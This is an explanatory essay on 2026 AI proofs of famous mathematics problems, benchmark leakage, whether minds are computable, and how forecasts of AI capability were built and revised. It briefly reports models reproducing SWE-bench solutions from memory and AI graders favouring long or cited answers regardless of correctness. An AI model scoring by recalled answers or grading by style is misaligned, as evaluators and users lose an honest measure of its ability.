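OpenAI's best-known result needed less mathematical direction from people and much more computing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that such a breakdown can happen. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force sets it moving, and a vortex forms that shrinks and speeds up. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the Clay Institute's official description of the problem allows such a force.

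The system consisted of AI agents, copies of a model that could run code and message one another. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, and another AI model took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked about 880,000 hours on Navier–Stokes, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI could afford this for a famous problem, but a mathematics department could not afford to replace a lecturer with a system run at this scale.

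NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have found the 166-page paper very hard to learn from. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, so the Lean check is less informative than it looked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says that its models may have found two proofs. If so, Lean has verified one, and people still have to check the one in the paper by reading it.

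Outsiders have had less time, or less opportunity, to check several other claims from the same autumn:

| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a thin needle, holds in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI has released the proof and experts are studying it |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI has released the proof and experts are studying it |
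| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically well founded (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI) | 20 November | In late November nobody outside the team had checked it |

The second claim would affect what computer scientists believe about difficult searches. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, when each condition in the guest-list problem involves at most three people, the work must grow by at least some fixed percentage with each extra guest. If the hypothesis is false, methods exist that bring this percentage as close to zero as you like. P ≠ NP could still be true, because the work could still grow faster than any polynomial.

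### Benchmarks and leaked answers

Before 2026, most of the evidence for machine ability came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence because the answers leak into the training data, the tests are badly designed, and developers tune their models to do well on them.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from public code projects. An AI system solves a problem if its code passes the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this subset. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.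 They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Remembering an answer raises a model's score, while a faulty test that rejects a correct solution lowers it. The audit therefore shows that the score is unreliable, but not whether it was too high or too low. The figure of 59.4 per cent comes from problems that a strong model found difficult, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark is faulty.

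Landgrebe and Smith compare this benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, a later one that includes private company code to prevent leaks. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, when similar models scored over 70 per cent on the older benchmark. They acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from leaked answers.

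Results from other kinds of test can also be unreliable. When researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect when this has happened. When one AI model marks another's answers, it tends to give higher marks to long answers and those with citations, whether or not they are right. On a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

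The answer to an unsolved problem cannot be leaked, because nobody knows it. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis was available to memorise, for example, and a confident style does not affect whether a proof passes a proof checker. This is a strong reply to the charge that machines only repeat stored answers, but it needs two qualifications.

First, unsolved problems often have unpublished partial answers. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that mathematicians working on problems close to Navier–Stokes had used OpenAI's programming tool Codex for months, sometimes with unpublished drafts. OpenAI says its researchers and agents had no access to this private work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models. Nobody has shown that any of the mathematicians' ideas reached the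 model, and a leaked idea would have helped it much less than a leaked proof.

Second, a benchmark counts failures as well as successes, while a list of solved problems usually leaves the failures out. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted in early September, so more than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. These included others of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Institute offers prizes. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, by Understanding AI's count. To compare the model with a mathematician, we would also need to know how many problems it tried, how long it spent on them and how people chose them.

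Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks do not show that machines lack ability, let alone that no machine could ever have general intelligence.

### Who chose the question?

The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns only the ability to prove things, which is one part of scientific skill. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Institute put it and the Navier–Stokes problem on its prize list in 2000.

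People also chose when to use AI on the problem. NPR quotes the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Knowing that a problem is ready to be solved is valuable because it helps researchers decide where a large effort might succeed.

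The machines still made some choices. A long proof needs intermediate results that nobody has stated before, and whoever is looking for the proof has to guess which results will help. Claude made some of these choices in parts of the argument that Alpöge had not mastered. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between two fields. Once mathematicians understand the proof, they will be able to say whether it contains such an idea. If it does, that will be evidence that AI can form good hypotheses as well as prove what people ask it to.

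Hassabis thinks making a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem. Hassabis and Manyika discuss testing for this kind of creativity by training an AI system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Early in 2026, Hassabis said the answer was clearly no. He would also want to see several other examples, such as a new conjecture that mathematicians agree is important, or a game as elegant as Go.

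The 1910 test avoids leaked answers because nobody could have written about general relativity before it existed. Much of what Einstein needed was already in print, including his 1905 work on special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, so judges could check whether the system's theory gave that figure.

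The test would still be hard to run fairly. One modern preface to an old book could leak the answer. If the researchers asked the system to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they would be choosing the question for it, and choosing the question was part of Einstein's achievement. There is also much less text from before 1910 than developers use to train a modern model, so the system might fail for lack of data.

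Passing this test would be excellent evidence that a program can make a great discovery. But nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed it too, so failing would show little about whether AI can match scientists. A better comparison would use many cut-off dates and less exceptional discoveries. Judges could then compare the system's proposals with those that working physicists published in the following years, without being told which came from the system.

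### What success shows

The usual argument that AI can match human scientists assumes that the brain is computable. That assumption is unnecessary once a program has done a scientist's work. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is direct evidence that programs can find deep proofs, and it would be equally good evidence if the human mind were not computable.

For the same reason, it does not prove that minds are computable. Perhaps mathematicians find proofs by a process no program can follow, and Claude found this one in another way. Alpöge chose the approach, so a defender of this view could also claim that the non-computational step was his. That answer is less convincing for Navier–Stokes, where people chose the problem and set up the agents, but OpenAI credits the proof to its system.

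Success can still be some evidence for the premise. Suppose you thought a machine had an 80 per cent chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis if mathematical insight is computable, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not, because there might be another route to the proof. If the machine succeeds, your odds on computability should double, so even odds become two to one. Someone who always expected machines to find another route should hardly change their mind. Lucas, for example, thought engineers would eventually be able to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, so he could accept the result without giving up his argument.

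The results are more damaging to theories that predicted failure at these tasks. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose describes a chess position in which a wall of pawns protects White from much stronger black pieces. White can draw by moving the king about behind the wall. The chess computer Deep Thought instead used a pawn to take a rook, which broke the wall and lost the game. Penrose took the mistake as a sign that the computer had no understanding of chess. But it was one program's mistake, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any human champion. If understanding helps people play chess, programs can gain at least as much from other methods.

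The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. Lean checks proofs by fixed rules, so the hypothesis turned out to be a theorem of a known formal system, and Gödel's theorem never implied that programs cannot prove such statements. The proof does make it harder to believe, more broadly, that a machine without conscious understanding will be bad at difficult mathematics. Bishop argued that AI systems make mistakes because they understand nothing. If he is right that they understand nothing, then helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not require understanding.

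In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would not cope with unfamiliar sequences of tokens. They cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues of the limits of AI "reasoning" models. Six weeks after the prediction, Claude helped to produce 17 million lines of proof that nobody had written before, so the prediction fails for mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a proof belongs to what they call logic systems, which they agree computers handle well, and that their theory is about open environments such as a conversation or a market. That would be consistent, but their theory would then give no reason to expect AI to fall behind mathematicians.

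### What failure would show

The computability premise is that a suitable program exists. An AI system's failure is only the failure of one program with particular training, so it can't refute the premise. For example, no AI system had proved the Riemann hypothesis as of 2025, but that isn't evidence either way about whether a program could.

AI's current failures also aren't where we would expect them if the human mind had a non-computational ingredient. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Nobody thinks planning a wedding requires insight beyond every Turing machine. Defenders of such insight, from Lucas to Penrose, have looked for it in mathematics, where machines have recently done best.

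Feedback explains the pattern better. A proof checker can check a program's work within hours, and the program can try again thousands of times. No such checker exists for a wedding plan, and a biologist may wait months for one experiment to test her hypothesis. If this explanation is right, AI will do worst in the sciences where testing an idea is slow and expensive, and it should improve there when somebody builds a faster test, such as Hassabis's simulated cell.

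A failure would be stronger evidence against the premise if it lasted many years in a field with plentiful data and quick, reliable checks, while programs kept improving at everything else. It would be stronger still if someone had predicted it from a theory of what brains do that programs cannot.

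## How much should the claim change a forecast of AI capability?

To forecast whether AI will match human scientists by a certain year, you can ask two easier questions: how likely is a match if the computability premise is true, and how likely is it if the premise is false? The premise here means that a program could reproduce the whole process by which a scientist reaches her answers. If it required only the same answers, it would be true whatever minds are like, because a program could look them up in a giant table.

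Write *C* for the premise and *M* for a match by the chosen year. Then

P(*M*) = P(*C*) × P(*M* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*M* if not *C*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident in the premise. You think AI has a 60 per cent chance of matching human scientists if the premise is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, because AI might reach the same results by another route. Your forecast is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.585, or 58.5 per cent.

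If somebody then proved the premise, your forecast would rise by only 1.5 points, to 60 per cent. If you instead decided that the right program would be harder to find than you had thought, and cut your forecast assuming the premise is true from 60 per cent to 40, your overall forecast would fall by 19 points, to 39.5 per cent. An ordinary change of mind about engineering would therefore move your forecast much more than settling a question that philosophers have argued about for decades.

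The premise matters more to people who doubt it, especially if they also think that no other route exists:

| Confidence in the premise | Forecast if the other route has a 30% chance | Forecast if there is no other route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 95% | 58.5% | 57% |
| 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 10% | 33% | 6% |

Somebody in the bottom right-hand corner should multiply her forecast by ten if she comes to accept the premise. The premise should add almost nothing to the forecast of somebody who already accepts it.

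A person can believe that the mind is computable and still forecast low AI capability. Landgrebe and Smith agree that a computer could simulate the mind if someone supplied the right equations, and van Rooij and colleagues hold that thinking is computation. Yet both groups expect AI to fall far short of people, because they think the chance of finding the right program is close to zero.

The claim that the mind is computable also doesn't tell us when AI will match human scientists. If minds are computable now, they were computable in 1950, so the claim alone gives no reason to expect a match in 2035 rather than 2095. Forecasters who wanted to base a date on the brain had to estimate how much computing it does.

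### How much computing does a brain do?

The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith assumes that powerful enough computers could in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He calls this assumption widely shared, though he names Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose among the sceptics, and he says he won't defend it.

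Carlsmith measures computation in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The most common way to estimate the brain's computation is to count the signals between neurons. Carlsmith cites a version by Max Tegmark in which about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each have about 10<sup>4</sup> connections and fire about once a second. That makes 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second, and if each signal takes one operation to model, a computer needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to model them all.

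The weak point is the assumption of one operation per signal. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simple model of the brain's networks would need 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, while one that followed the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10<sup>43</sup>. The relevant figure depends on how much of the biology affects performance, which neuroscientists do not yet know.

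Carlsmith therefore compared several methods. One starts from a part of the brain whose job engineers can already imitate. Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's work takes 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. Another method calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 10<sup>22</sup> bits a second.

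Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that matching it requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a new one but not whether fewer would do.

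In 2020 a graphics chip that performed 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have reached 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for about $100,000. Nobody could make ten such chips do a scientist's work. A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough connections, but the main obstacle was that nobody had the program, which Carlsmith warns "may be very hard to create".

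The estimate depends on the premise more than the example forecast does. If brains do something that no program can simulate, no number of operations is enough to copy them. A machine might still get the same results in a different way, but we couldn't work out how much computing that would take by counting synapses.

### From running a program to finding one

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to forecast when developers could afford to *train* a system with abilities like ours. The research group Epoch AI explained her 2020 draft report in a guide of 2022. Her target was "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and asked how much computing had gone into producing it. The question has several reasonable answers, which she called biological anchors, and she gave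 each a weight:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after up to about 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
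| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to about 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a roundworm. In the neural network anchors, the "horizon" is roughly how much experience a system needs to show whether a change to it was an improvement. The result is immediate for a program learning to finish sentences, but might take years for one learning to choose research problems.

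The weights add up to 90 per cent, and Cotra kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would spend. In her model, transformative AI had about an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She chose 2050 as her median.

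A reader who doubts that minds are computable could count that doubt as part of the remaining 10 per cent, but that 10 per cent must also cover every ordinary reason why training might need more computing power.

Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second allows a rough check on the lifetime anchor. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, so at that rate a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 30. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by Epoch's estimate, around twenty times the brain's total. GPT-4 could state far more facts than any person, but it could not do a scientist's job.

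GPT-4 shows that using as many operations as a brain does doesn't guarantee the same ability. The figure of 10<sup>15</sup> may be too low, or GPT-4's training may have got much less out of each operation than a child's brain, which has a head start from evolution. Either could explain the gap, though a sceptic might take it as a sign that brains do something programs can't. Cotra expected training to be less efficient. Her own figure for the lifetime anchor was about 10<sup>27</sup> before adjustment, and she raised it partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

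Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, although he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. The evolution anchor is the natural upper bound, because engineers with as much computing as evolution used should be able to repeat what its blind search achieved. This anchor is the part of the method that depends most on the premise, because repeating evolution's search inside a computer would produce a human-like mind only if a program can be one.

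### Why the date moved

By 2026 Cotra's median looked too late to many forecasters, for reasons that have nothing to do with what minds are. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to the growth rate of "effective compute", a measure that combines growth in computing with improvements in algorithms. Cotra's model had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, because each year developers used about 3.6 times as much computing and algorithms became about three times as efficient.

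Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the true figure was nearer 200 per cent. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition for her estimate, and wrote at the time that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and Cotra's middle anchors are about 10<sup>12</sup> times higher. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median date was later than the 22-year figure implies because she expected growth to slow down. When John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the date came out at 2030.

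The retrospective also revisits critics' original objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model, despite its many parts, depended on one or two guesses, which turned out to be a good criticism. Someone could raise either objection without doubting that a program could do what a brain does.

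### Forecasting without the brain

Some forecasts never used the brain at all. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), describes an Open Philanthropy report that asked what you should expect if you knew only how long people had been trying to build AI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. It adapts an old rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. In its simplest form, after *n* failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* tries is

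*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If each year from 1956 to 2021 counts as one try, then *n* is 65, and the chance of success in the following 15 years is 15/81, or about 19 per cent. The report's adapted version gave a best guess of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky also drew on evidence about AI itself and gave higher estimates of more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

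We can use the rule without deciding whether the premise is true. A long run of failures would lower the forecast whether the cause was a non-computational mind or a shortage of good ideas.

Forecasters can now extrapolate from measurements of how AI systems perform, which are a better basis for forecasts than failures. Some combine many test scores into a single index and follow its growth. Others track the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The research organisation METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions about this measure from a panel of AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

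When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours and 6 minutes, so these groups were disagreeing about how fast AI would improve.

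A third kind of evidence is how much AI research AI systems can do themselves. If they can speed up their own development, every later milestone will come sooner. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions from late 2025 about this possibility. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months.

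FutureSearch recounts that two well-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved the dates in their AI forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. The belief that minds are computable is consistent with both the later and the earlier dates, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Forecasters who extend measured trends assume that the methods that worked for the last skill will work for the next one. Performance on software tasks with clear tests of success is easier to measure than skill at choosing a research question. A forecaster who extends METR's trend line to all of science assumes that AI will improve at choosing questions at a similar pace. Even if the human mind is computable, that would not make this a safe assumption.

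### Is there doubt about the premise in current forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Under its definition, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

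Someone who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), a 60 per cent chance by 2065, and a 20 per cent chance of not arriving this century. That last figure limits how much she can doubt that the mind is computable. If she thinks a non-computational mind would rule out AGI, she can put the chance that the mind is non-computational at no more than 20 per cent. The limit rises to 40 per cent if she thinks AI would still have an even chance of reaching AGI by another route.

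Her actual doubt is probably much smaller than 20 per cent, because that figure also has to cover wars, regulation, stalled research, systems that are capable enough but cost six times as much as a person, and a panel that can't agree on what it is looking at. Questions about what other panellists will say are awkward to ask, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after critics found a mistake in how it had presented one of them.

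That first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), measured how much 339 experts disagreed. About 49 per cent of the variation in their forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and 51 per cent from differences between experts. The questions included how much electricity AI will use and how many adults will turn to it for companionship. Answering these questions doesn't require a theory of the mind, so disagreement on this scale is normal in AI forecasting.

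One question comes closer to the premise. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81 per cent, and another quarter gave less than 30. Some of the low forecasts may have come from people who thought mathematical insight was beyond programs, but people who simply expected slow progress would also have given low forecasts.

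Forecasts also differ because of how questions are worded. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed AI researchers for the organisation AI Impacts and asked how likely advanced AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The median researcher in the same survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116. That is 66 years later than the institute's median for AGI, which leaves out physical work and assumes that AGI will arrive.

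### What the sceptics dispute

The most quoted sign of doubt among researchers is a survey that accompanied AAAI (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of the field. TechSpot reports that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. According to The Decoder, about half of the respondents worked in North America and two-thirds worked in universities, so the survey is weaker evidence of what researchers at the companies that build the largest models think.

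The survey question was about a method, so someone who is certain that the mind is a computer program can still answer "very unlikely" if she thinks developers are building the wrong program. In the invented example, she would lower the 60 per cent for any year before a better method is found and keep the 95 per cent unchanged. The survey also predates AI's 2026 results in mathematics, which might have changed some answers.

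Individual sceptics tend to argue the same way. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay, says that AI models cannot learn from video nearly as well as language models learn from text. It argues that more computing and data will not fix this, because it is an unsolved research problem. But it adds that "eventually this will be solved", so its objection is not that no program could perform the task.

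The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of relying on language models, have both proposed alternatives. LeCun favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Either design would run on an ordinary computer. If one of them supplied what language models lack, the critics would have been right about language models, and AI could still match human scientists.
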